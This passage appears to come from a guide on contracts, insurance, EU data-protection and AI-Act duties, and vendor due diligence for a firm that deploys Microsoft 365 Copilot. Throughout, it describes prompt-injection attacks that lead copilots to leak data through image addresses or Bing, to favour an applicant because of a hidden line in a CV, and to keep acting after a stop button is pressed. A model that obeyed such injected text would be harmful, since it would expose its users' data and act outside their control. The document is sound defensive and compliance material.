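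A separate clause covers uses in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage. For these uses, the customer must cover Microsoft's losses without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. An agent that tells a chemical plant what pressure to set on a Lindhaven pump might well fall into this category, though one that summarises delivery dates clearly would not.

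The provision in the Product Terms closest to prompt injection bans customers and their users from evading the restrictions in "metaprompts", Microsoft's word for the standing instructions. Because the ban covers only customers and their users, it doesn't protect Lindhaven against an attack in a stranger's email. It could also apply to a customer that tests its own copilot by attacking it, so Lindhaven should check Microsoft's rules on testing first.

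### When the vendor has to report a leak

Microsoft must notify a customer when it becomes aware of a security breach that led to unauthorised disclosure of the customer's data. It does not have to report a newly discovered flaw unless it also knows that someone's data was disclosed, and it has no duty to report an attack it never detects. This is consistent with Microsoft not telling customers about EchoLeak while it was repairing the flaw.

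It is less certain that every successful injection counts as a "breach of security". In EchoLeak, nobody broke into a server or stole a password, and Copilot read only what the user could read. Microsoft would still find it hard to deny a breach after cataloguing the flaw as a critical vulnerability. Lindhaven would find it harder to argue that there was a breach if Noor had approved an injected draft, because Microsoft could regard the disclosure as authorised.

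Anthropic's 48-hour deadline is firmer than Microsoft's wording, but it applies only to personal data, while Microsoft's clause covers all customer data. If Lindhaven used Claude and lost a price list with no names in it, Anthropic's clause would not apply.

Sources differ on whether Microsoft must notify customers of a breach within a set number of hours. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that the data protection addendum requires notice within 72 hours. The notification clause in the April 2025 edition contains no number, though Microsoft's documentation page *GDPR breach notification* refers to a 72-hour timeline. A customer that needs a fixed deadline should check whether its own edition of the addendum contains one.

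Microsoft may send the notice by email, and the customer is responsible for keeping its contact details up to date. At a company of Lindhaven's size, the registered contact may be an administrator who has left the company.

### A leak that costs more than the cap

Suppose Lindhaven pays €30 a month for each of 150 Copilot licences. The cap equals its fees over 12 months, which are 150 × €30 × 12 = €54,000. An attack then leaks the price list, some supplier drawings and a few employees' details. All the amounts are invented.

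| Loss | Amount | Likely treatment under Microsoft's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigators | €60,000 | Direct loss, subject to the cap |
| Lawyers, and letters to the people and suppliers affected | €35,000 | Direct loss, subject to the cap |
| Compensation to a supplier for its drawings | €45,000 | Disputable; at best a direct loss |
| Profit lost when a competitor undercuts Lindhaven's prices | €200,000 | Excluded |
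| Total | €340,000 | |

With direct losses D and a cap C, the most Lindhaven can recover is the smaller of the two:

min(D, C) = min(€140,000, €54,000) = €54,000.

Even if Lindhaven wins, it bears the other €286,000, or 84 per cent of the loss. To get the €54,000, it would have to prove that Microsoft broke the contract, and the legal costs could use up much of the award. If the claim fails, Lindhaven bears the whole loss.

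Like many contracts, Microsoft's lifts the liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, but the cap still applies to customer data, which is the material a copilot reads. The UK copy also lifts the cap for wilful misconduct and gross negligence. Lindhaven would find gross negligence difficult to prove against a vendor that had several defences running and fixed the flaw once it knew.

The cap depends on the number of licences, however damaging the leaked information is. If only Noor and nine colleagues had Copilot, an attacker would have fewer mailboxes to try, but the cap would be €3,600 and the price list would be worth just as much.

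Microsoft could argue that its Data Protection Addendum does not apply to SearchLeak or to one ReLeak chain, because Bing carried the stolen data in both. Microsoft's Product Terms exclude Bing from the addendum when it works as a connected service. That exclusion seems meant for people who choose to search with Bing from inside another product. In these attacks the data came from Copilot, which the addendum covers, so Lindhaven would have the stronger argument.

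### Why the copyright indemnity does not cover a leak

Microsoft advertises the Customer Copyright Commitment, an indemnity for its AI products. An indemnity is a promise to bear someone else's loss. If a publisher sues Lindhaven over a brochure written by Copilot that copies the publisher's text, Microsoft will defend the case and pay the judgment or approved settlement. This applies only if Lindhaven left the safety systems on and had the right to use the material it put in.

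The commitment covers claims by outsiders that the output infringes their intellectual property. When a price list leaks, Lindhaven bears the loss itself and has no outsider's claim to defend. A supplier whose drawings leaked might sue, but over Lindhaven's failure to keep them secret. The supplier could try to call the leak theft of a trade secret, which Microsoft's general indemnity does mention. But that clause requires a claim that Microsoft's product itself misappropriated the secret, and here the attacker took it.

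The commitment shows that a vendor can insure customers against some of what a model does, provided that they keep its filters on. Microsoft could make a similar offer for injections, paying customers who kept the recommended settings if an attack got through. A vendor has a serious reason to hesitate, because one flaw like EchoLeak exposes every customer at once, whereas copyright claims tend to arrive one at a time. The vendor could limit the total payout for that reason, and even a modest guarantee would give it more to lose from a weak filter than it has now.

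### Which terms a customer can change

The cap on Microsoft's liability is standard wording. Law Insider, a contract database, lists the same sentence in 28 contracts, and it also appears in the UK government copy. Very large buyers do get changes. For example, Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies require an agency to comply only with federal laws under the data addendum. A bank or ministry may be able to get a higher cap for data breaches, a notice period in hours or better audit rights. Vendors are much less likely to change the disclaimers on AI output, which reflect how the product works for every customer.

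Lindhaven will probably buy through a reseller, which sets the price and payment terms and may negotiate both. It should be careful with a reseller's assurances about security, because resellers have no authority to make agreements on Microsoft's behalf. If the reseller's salesperson promises that Copilot is safe against prompt injection, Lindhaven can hold only the reseller to that promise. Lindhaven could more usefully ask the reseller to take on work it can do itself, such as reviewing the settings every quarter.

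Vendors can also change their terms. Anthropic may revise its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. Microsoft generally keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, but it can attach new terms to new features. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records four revisions of its rules on responsible AI use between May and November.

PPC Land reports that in May 2026 Microsoft shortened its notice period for new subprocessors that support AI functions. It now tells customers 30 days before such a subprocessor receives their data, down from at least six months, though customers can keep the subprocessor switched off until at least six months after the notice. A customer that still objects may leave without penalty, but PPC Land notes that this could mean giving up email, Teams and file storage too. A new subprocessor can change which company supplies the AI, and models differ in how well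 they resist injections, so Lindhaven has a security reason as well as a privacy one to read these notices.

### What certificates test

Vendors often answer security questions with a list of certificates and audit reports. These are useful because Lindhaven could never inspect Microsoft's data centres itself. But they mostly cover how a company manages security, and a well-managed company can still sell a copilot that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

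| Certificate or assessment | What it examines | What it leaves open about injection |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accountant checks a vendor's controls against criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, confidentiality, privacy and others. Type I covers their design on one date, Type II also how they worked over a period | Whether any of the controls concerns injections, and how often one succeeds |
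| ISO 27001 | Whether the organisation has a working system for finding and treating information security risks | Whether it treated injection as a major risk, and how well the treatment works |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the organisation manages AI responsibly, including risk and impact assessments | Any pass mark for the product itself |
| IRAP | Approved assessors compare a service with the Australian government's security manual | How the copilot performs with the customer's own settings and data |

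A vendor can comply with ISO 27001 while a known flaw remains unrepaired, because the standard requires an orderly process for handling flaws. Microsoft's addendum that took effect on 1 April 2025 required its security measures to comply with the standard. On that date, Microsoft had known about the EchoLeak flaw for some months and had not yet repaired it.

The Australian assessment covers Microsoft 365 with Copilot at the "Protected" level, the highest available for a public cloud service there. Microsoft still tells agencies that Copilot needs specific configuration in a sensitive environment. A Dutch pump maker that bought the same product and kept its old folder permissions could not rely on that assessment for its own setup.

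The full audit reports are more useful than the certification logos. Microsoft promises that its reports will clearly disclose the auditor's material findings, and customers can read them if they keep them confidential. Anthropic provides SOC 2 reports and, on request, a summary of its latest penetration test. Both companies let customers commission their own audit, generally at the customer's expense. Microsoft also charges for the time its staff spend on the audit, so most small companies cannot afford one.

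### How to read a commissioned test

A penetration test, in which hired specialists attack a product, is more relevant to prompt injection than a certificate is. Microsoft commissioned Casaba Security to test nine Copilot implementations for ordinary software flaws and for the ten main risks that OWASP lists for language models, the first of which is prompt injection. Microsoft writes in its overview that it promptly resolved the findings, but it does not date the test, describe the attacks or list what Casaba found. A customer should look for these details in the report itself.

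The scope should list the nine implementations. A test of Copilot in Word reveals little about an agent that sends email, and a test that left out the code interpreter could not have found the sandbox escape. The date matters because Microsoft keeps adding features. If Casaba finished before June 2026, its report cannot cover the generally available version of Copilot Cowork.

Readers should mainly check whether the testers adapted their attacks to Copilot's defences or worked through a fixed list. The report should also state how many attempts the testers made, which filters were running and whether the testers had access to the standing instructions. A finding marked "resolved" can mean that Casaba repeated the attack and it failed, or only that Microsoft reported a change. Readers should also look for risks that Microsoft decided to accept.

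An old or narrow report can also make a product look worse than it is. *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) discusses an outside test that showed how quickly an attacker with a stolen account could find files through Copilot. According to the article, the testers seem not to have considered two recent controls, the DLP policy for Copilot and Restricted Content Discovery. But it adds that such controls are worthless unless customers turn them on.

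### How insurers treat AI incidents

Since the contract leaves most of the loss with Lindhaven, the company may want to insure it. A cyber policy typically pays for investigators, lawyers and notices to the people affected, and for claims by outsiders. Cover for a prompt injection can depend on how the policy defines the insured event. Many policies require a security failure or unauthorised access to the customer's systems. An insurer could object that Copilot acted inside Noor's authorised session and that nobody gained access to anything. Lindhaven could answer that the attacker had no authority to direct Copilot.

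Some insurers have removed this doubt by explicitly covering AI incidents. In 2024, Coalition, an American cyber insurer, introduced an endorsement that counts a security failure caused by AI as an insured event. Others have moved to exclude AI. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard wording that Verisk drafts for American insurers. They apply to general liability policies, which cover matters such as injury, property damage and defamation, so they affect cover for a data leak less than one might expect. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for directors' and professional liability policies. If a policy does not mention AI, cover depends on its general wording.

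Suppose the insurer accepts Lindhaven's claim for the €340,000 leak in the example, and the policy covers the first three losses with an excess of €10,000. The insurer pays €130,000. Lindhaven still bears €210,000, nearly all of it lost profit, because cyber policies rarely pay for the commercial value of a stolen secret. If the insurer then tries to recover its money from Microsoft, the same €54,000 cap applies.

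If Copilot repeats an attacker's forged bank details and Lindhaven pays into that account, no data has leaked, so the claim falls under cover for payment fraud, which often has a much lower limit. Insurers commonly require the company to have confirmed new bank details by telephone. If nobody rang the supplier, the insurer may refuse the claim.

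## What the law requires of the deployer

The cap on Microsoft's liability binds only Microsoft and Lindhaven, so an employee whose details leak through Copilot may still be able to claim compensation from either company. In the EU, that right comes from data protection law, which applies whenever a copilot handles personal data. The EU's AI Act adds duties, mainly for certain uses of a copilot, and most of those duties do not apply until December 2027.

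### A leak of employees' data

Suppose Daan, who works in Lindhaven's personnel department, asks Copilot who will be back at work next week. Copilot fetches the absence list along with a stranger's email containing hidden instructions. Following the instructions, Copilot writes the names and expected return dates of twelve employees on sick leave into an image address, and the attacker's server receives them, much as in EchoLeak.

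The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Lindhaven is the controller because it decided to keep absence records and let Copilot read them, and Microsoft is its processor. Another company becomes a subprocessor if it handles the data on Microsoft's behalf, for instance by running a model on its own servers. A company that only supplies a model for Microsoft to run is not a subprocessor. If a subprocessor fails to meet its data protection obligations, Microsoft remains fully liable to Lindhaven.

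The attack does not change these roles. A processor becomes a controller if it decides for itself what to use the data for, but Microsoft never decided to send the list to anyone.

An absence list is health data, which has special protection under Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so a leaked price list would mostly fall outside it.

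### Choosing the vendor and securing the data

Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate technical and organisational measures. In guidelines adopted in 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats this as a continuing duty and tells controllers to check a processor's guarantees at appropriate intervals. Lindhaven therefore cannot rely only on an assessment it made when it bought Copilot. After the ReLeak disclosures, it would need a reason to think Microsoft's guarantees were still sufficient.

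Under the same guidelines, a controller, even a small company, may not accept unlawful terms on the grounds that the vendor is too large to negotiate with. If Lindhaven concluded that Microsoft's standard terms did not satisfy Article 28, and Microsoft would not change them, its only lawful choice would be to keep personal data away from Copilot.

Article 32 requires both companies to secure the data with measures that suit the risk and take account of the state of the art and the cost. Microsoft must do this for the filters and servers it runs, and Lindhaven for the permissions and settings it controls. Lindhaven cannot meet its own duty by pointing to Microsoft's. Under Article 24 of the European Union regulation, Lindhaven must also be able to show that it took appropriate measures.

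File permissions alone may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an AI system's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the first. In the example, Daan was allowed to open the absence list, and the harm came from what Copilot did with it.

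The law requires security measures to be adequate, not perfect. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of more than six million people online. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that a data controller's measures were inadequate, but that in a claim for damages the controller must prove they were adequate.

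That reasoning would apply to an injection too. Lindhaven would have to explain, for example, why it let Copilot process outside email for the four people in its personnel department. It could reply that the rule for excluding such email was available only in preview and that applicants' emails come from outside. A court might still find the choice harder to defend for Daan than for Noor, because his files are more sensitive and Copilot's help with strangers' emails is probably less useful to him.

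### The 72-hour deadline

When Microsoft becomes aware of the leak, Article 33 requires it to tell Lindhaven without undue delay, but sets no limit in hours. Lindhaven must then notify the Dutch data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The Board's guidance on breaches treats a controller as aware once its processor has informed it. If Microsoft's message arrives at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, Lindhaven has until 10 a.m. on Friday to notify the authority, even if the attack happened months earlier. It can send further details later.

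The deadline is harder to apply if Microsoft sends no message and Lindhaven learns of ReLeak from the news. A flaw in a product is not yet a breach of Lindhaven's data. According to the Board, a controller may investigate briefly, and the 72 hours start once the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Copilot's records may never provide that certainty. If they show that Copilot read a suspicious email together with the absence list, Lindhaven would do better to notify early, since the Board says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

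Lindhaven must also inform the twelve employees if the leak is likely to put them at high risk, a risk that is easier to argue for health data than for office telephone numbers. It must keep its own record of the breach even if it notifies no one.

### What Lindhaven can recover from Microsoft

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and other harm, such as distress. A controller is liable for damage from processing that infringes the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as the security duty in Article 32, or went against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In the Bulgarian case, the court held that the agency could not escape liability merely by showing that outsiders had caused the damage. It also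 held that fear of misuse can count as harm.

If both companies are responsible, each is liable to the employees for the whole amount. The employees can therefore sue Lindhaven, which is familiar and nearby, without working out whose mistake mattered more. Lindhaven can then claim back Microsoft's share.

Suppose a court awards each of the twelve employees €500 and finds Microsoft two-thirds responsible. Lindhaven pays 12 × €500 = €6,000 and can recover €4,000 from Microsoft. Real awards can be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 each for people whose only harm was losing control of data that outsiders had collected from Facebook.

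The right to recover Microsoft's share covers only compensation to the people affected. Investigators and lawyers would probably cost Lindhaven far more than €6,000, and it could seek to recover those costs only under the contract.

| Cost of the leak | Who pays at first | What Lindhaven can claim from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to employees | Whichever company they sue, if both are responsible | Microsoft's share, under Article 82 |
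| Investigators, lawyers and letters to employees | Lindhaven | Whatever the contract allows, up to its cap |
| Fine for Lindhaven's own failings | Lindhaven | Nothing under Article 82, and a contract claim would be doubtful |
| Fine for Microsoft's failings | Microsoft | Not applicable |

Fines for breaking Articles 28, 32 or 33 can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator must consider how responsible each company was, taking into account the measures it had in place. Lindhaven could therefore be fined for careless permissions even if Microsoft's filter was also at fault, and Microsoft could likewise be fined for its filter.

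If both companies prove that they took appropriate measures, neither may owe the employees anything.

### When using a copilot is high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as it now reads.

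An office copilot's classification as high-risk depends mainly on whether its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list includes analysing and filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring employees' performance. It does not cover Noor's question about delivery dates, or Daan asking Copilot how many people applied for a vacancy. If Daan has Copilot rank the forty applicants, he is probably using it for a high-risk purpose.

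Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A system that only puts every CV into the same layout might qualify, but one that scores the candidates would not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left the other two dates in the table unchanged:

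| Rule | Original date | Date under the amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but a milder duty since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

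Article 4 is the only one of these rules that already applies to Lindhaven's ordinary use of Copilot. It now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The article does not mention prompt injection, but teaching Noor what to check before she approves a draft would be a sensible way to comply.

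National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. The GDPR already applies in full to recruitment. Among other things, it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as rejecting a job applicant.

The act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on sale before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A company that runs its own copy of a recruitment program could keep the old version, but a Copilot customer cannot, because Microsoft changes the product on its own servers.

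### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Suppose Lindhaven buys a recruitment copilot that its vendor sells for screening applicants. The vendor is then the "provider", the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and Lindhaven is the deployer. From December 2027, Article 26 will require Lindhaven to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
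- assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it;
- make sure the input data is relevant and representative, as far as Lindhaven controls it;
- monitor the system, and if it seems to present a risk, stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell the applicants, and its own workers where the system affects them, that it uses such a system.

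Several of these duties are relevant to David C's example of an injection, a hidden line in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate. Lindhaven does not control what applicants write, so the duty on input data would help little, and oversight matters more. If the responsible employee reads only the ten CVs that the copilot ranks highest, they may notice an unqualified applicant near the top, but will never see the good applicant whom the injection pushed into eleventh place. Reading a few rejected CVs each time would give the employee a chance of finding such applicants.

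By default, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records expire after 180 days, which is slightly short of the six months (181 to 184 days) required by the duty on logs. If Lindhaven used that product for a high-risk purpose, it would have to extend the retention period.

A leak of applicants' data might also count as a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Lindhaven would have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authority that supervises AI products, in addition to giving any notice required under the GDPR.

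Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. So must companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A Dutch municipality that uses AI to screen job applicants would have to make this assessment, but a pump maker would not.

### The provider's duty to resist attacks

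Article 15 comes closest to a legal requirement for defences against prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter the systems' "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, such as the hidden line in the CV, and against attacks on confidentiality, such as EchoLeak.

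The article does not mention prompt injection, but a provider would struggle to argue that this wording excludes it. The provider could more plausibly dispute how much protection it owes, because Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks and sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider may also meet the requirement through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but only if that act covers its product. The act applies to hardware and software products and excludes many purely online services.

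Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not protect Noor when she asks about delivery dates, even though her mailbox is exposed to the same attack.

### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. If Lindhaven adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot to rank applicants, and Microsoft had not intended that use, Lindhaven could become the provider of a high-risk system.

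It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation kept for ten years, a conformity assessment, a CE marking and, for recruitment, an entry in an EU database. The amended act simplifies some of this for small and medium-sized companies. Lindhaven would also have to meet the resilience requirements in Article 15, even though it cannot inspect or change the product's injection filters.

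Microsoft would no longer count as the provider of that system, but would normally have to help Lindhaven. The amended article requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing, all of which could be very useful to a customer worried about injections. However, this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the product terms could leave Lindhaven with all the duties and no right to this help.

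Lindhaven might still rely on another paragraph of the same article, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That paragraph has no equivalent exception for a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use. But Microsoft could object that it never agreed to supply a recruitment system, and a small company is unlikely to get such an agreement by arguing.

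It is unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. If Lindhaven builds an agent that ranks every applicant, it has clearly changed the software's purpose. If Daan once pastes three CVs into Copilot and asks which is best, calling Lindhaven a provider seems excessive, because any employee could then impose a provider's duties on their employer in a minute. The act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, and a regulator may set a different threshold.

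The act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions, advertising and sales statements. If Microsoft promoted Copilot for shortlisting candidates, Lindhaven could argue that it used Copilot for its intended purpose and that Microsoft was the provider. Lindhaven should keep a copy of any such promotion.

Building its own agent may make Lindhaven a provider even without a high-risk use, because the definition includes organisations that develop a system and put it into service for their own use under their own name. The consequences for a delivery-date agent would be modest. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people dealing directly with such a system know it is AI, unless that is obvious.

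Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If Lindhaven had a turnover of €40 million (an invented figure), it would face a fine of at most €1.2 million.

### Financial firms in the EU and the US

Banks and insurers are less able than Lindhaven to blame a vendor. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations under DORA and financial services law. If an email containing a prompt injection made a bank's copilot disclose loan files, the bank could not defend itself to its supervisor by saying that Microsoft ran the filter.

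DORA also helps firms negotiate with vendors. Contracts must oblige the vendor to assist after an incident, free or at a price fixed in advance. Where the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also have extensive rights to inspect and audit the vendor. A bank, unlike Lindhaven, can therefore tell Microsoft that it cannot legally sign without these terms.

In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors put Microsoft's Irish company on a list of technology providers critical to the financial sector, which brings it under their direct oversight. This may help supervisors see weaknesses that no single bank could find, but each bank remains responsible for its own use of the copilot.

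In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. A dealer whose copilot reads credit applications must take reasonable steps to choose a vendor that can protect that information, require the protection by contract, and reassess the vendor periodically. These duties apply even to businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers, which are exempt from some of the rule's other requirements.

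The dealer must notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation. Data leaked through a single image address could hardly reach that threshold, but an agent that emails out customer records could.

Both laws require the customer to oversee its vendor, but neither specifies how well a copilot must resist injections. A firm could comply with both and still suffer a leak, but its oversight would be much harder to defend if it had never asked its vendor about injections.

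### What the Air Canada case decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims tribunal considered whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website said Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that explained this.

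Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

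The Air Canada decision would support a customer of Lindhaven who relied on a wrong price from a chatbot on its website. Lindhaven could not expect to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was a separate party. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada, and nobody had attacked Air Canada's chatbot. If an outsider's injection had produced the wrong price, Lindhaven could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the attacker had got past its safeguards.

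A data leak resembles the case even less. Moffatt lost money by believing a false statement, but the twelve employees in Daan's absence list were not misled and may never have used Copilot. Their claim would depend on whether Lindhaven and Microsoft had protected the data properly. The tribunal also had no reason to decide whether Air Canada could recover its money from a chatbot supplier, so the case does not help Lindhaven with a claim against Microsoft.

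## Due diligence before purchase and during use

The GDPR obliges Lindhaven to keep checking that Microsoft's guarantees are sufficient, but it does not specify how a pump maker should check a copilot. A workable procedure is to list what the copilot can reach, ask the vendor for evidence, test the product, set limits, decide whether to use it, and review that decision when something changes.

Suppose Lindhaven's Copilot licences come up for renewal in February 2027. Ilse, the managing director, bought them without any such check and now wants to treat the renewal as a new purchase. She gives the job to Ruben, the company's only IT administrator.

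### Listing what the copilot can reach

Ruben starts by listing what Copilot can read. He works from permission reports, because nobody at Lindhaven remembers who can open which folder. His list includes staff mailboxes, the shared mailbox for orders, Teams chats, SharePoint sites and a connector to the parts database.

Ruben then lists the outsiders who can put text where Copilot may find it. Anyone can email Noor or the orders mailbox. Job applicants send CVs, suppliers share files, customers fill in a form on the website, and anyone can publish a web page. He includes even long-standing suppliers, since an attacker may have taken over one of their mailboxes.

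Finally, he lists what Copilot can send or change, and whether a person has to approve it. Copilot can include links and images in its answers, and it can save files. Copilot Cowork could also send email if Lindhaven enabled it.

When Ruben compares the lists, he finds an agent that the service manager built in August and then forgot. It reads enquiries from the website form, looks up customer records and sends email, so it meets all three conditions for data theft. He switches it off the same day, before asking Microsoft anything.

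CoSAI recommends making an inventory of current and planned AI systems in the first week of an assessment. It asks for more evidence for systems that act more independently. For question answering, the lowest level, it requires little more than ordinary logs and a record of which tools the system may use. That is too little for a copilot that reads strangers' email, because EchoLeak attacked this kind of use. For an agent like Cowork, which acts after a person approves, CoSAI asks for evidence that the approval step works and a quarterly test of whether a person can stop the agent. The quarterly test is worth doing because PromptArmor's attacker kept access to Cowork even after the user pressed the stop button.

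Ruben can compile the lists alone, but he cannot judge how much damage a leaked contract would do. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) recommends involving the people responsible for the data and stating which data is out of bounds (*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, 2026). At Lindhaven, that means asking Noor about contracts and Daan about personnel files.

### Evidence to request

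CoSAI's minimum list of evidence for a finished product covers everything the vendor runs:

- For the model, the vendor should supply a description of its uses and limits, documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, a list of software components, and red-team results, which come from people who attack the model to find weaknesses.
- For the platform, it should supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and its commitments on handling incidents.
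- For agents, it should explain how they behave and how a person can override them.

Ruben does not need all of this. Bias evaluations matter for recruitment, but they don't show whether Copilot will follow instructions in a stranger's email. The red-team results, penetration tests and override documents are the most relevant. But CoSAI does not say that these must include an attack success rate, so a vendor could supply every item and still leave Ruben's main question unanswered.

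NCSC-IE advises buyers to put security requirements in the procurement specification instead of raising them after choosing a vendor. A buyer who has not yet signed can still choose another vendor. In the same guidance, NCSC-IE advises buyers to look at the vendor's own suppliers, including the model provider, and to review and keep the evidence they receive.

Some vendors may cite EN 304 223, the European standard for AI security on which the Irish guidance draws. The UK government supports the standard and suggests that small and medium-sized companies consider it. But the method for assessing conformity was still being prepared, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page. A vendor that claims certification should therefore explain who assessed the product and against what criteria.

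### Ten questions for the vendor

The answers in the table are invented. An adequate answer gives the customer a number, a date or a limit to check or act on, even if it is not reassuring.

| Question | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| In your latest test of this product with its normal filters on, how often did indirect injections succeed, and did the testers adapt to your defences? | "In October, 12 of 2,000 adaptive attempts succeeded. With 100 attempts each, testers broke 9 of 60 scenarios." | "We use the most secure model on the market." |
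| Which features did that test leave out? | "The code interpreter and connectors from other companies. We will test both by March." | "We test all our products continuously." |
| Is it a vulnerability if an injected email makes the copilot give a false answer but leaks nothing? | "No. We require a data leak or an unauthorised action. Here are our criteria." | "We take every report seriously." |
| How many days did you take to repair each of the last five injection flaws that outsiders reported? | "31, 48, 90, 104 and 150. Our first repair of the last one was incomplete." | "We fix critical issues promptly." |
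| If an injection takes our data, how soon will you tell us, and does that include data that is not personal? | "Within 48 hours of confirming it, for all customer data. See clause 9." | "We comply with all notification laws." |
| When you repair a flaw on your servers, will you tell us when it was open and how to search our logs? | "Yes. Each advisory gives both dates and a search query." | "No customer action is required." |
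| How much notice will you give of a feature that can read more data or take actions, and will it be off at first? | "Thirty days. Anything that can send data stays off until you enable it." | "Follow our blog for exciting updates." |
| Will you tell us before you change the model, and will you repeat the injection tests first? | "You get 14 days' notice and both sets of results. Automatic selection uses only models we have tested." | "We check every change for quality." |
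| After an attack, which emails, answers and outgoing requests could we see in the logs, and for how long? | "Emails and answers for 180 days. We search our own servers' requests for you within five days." | "The product includes full audit logging." |
| May we test the copilot with our own injections? | "Yes, in your own tenant, under these published rules." | "Our experts have already done that for you." |

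An answer can also miss the question unintentionally. *Copilot Business Trial*, from the IT reseller Softcat, addresses whether a company can stop Copilot from exposing payroll data or personnel records. It answers yes, because Copilot respects existing permissions and customers can add labels and other controls. This is a fair answer if the concern is curious colleagues, but it doesn't address prompt injection.

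A claim that a filter stops prompt injection should count against a vendor. According to IT Brief UK, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urges caution about such claims.

Microsoft is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire for a customer with 150 licences, so Ruben looks up what he can. He finds good answers on what counts as a vulnerability and on testing, because Microsoft publishes its criteria and rules. He can work out repair times from researchers' disclosures and download Casaba's test report from Microsoft's Service Trust Portal. He finds no attack success rate for the product. Microsoft writes that it catches "regressions that could adversely impact the user" when models change, but this is in a passage about the accuracy of answers. It does not mention repeating injection tests or telling customers about model changes in advance.

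### Whether questionnaires improve security

Many security specialists regard vendor questionnaires as a formality in which the sales team pastes in standard answers, the customer files them, and the product does not change.

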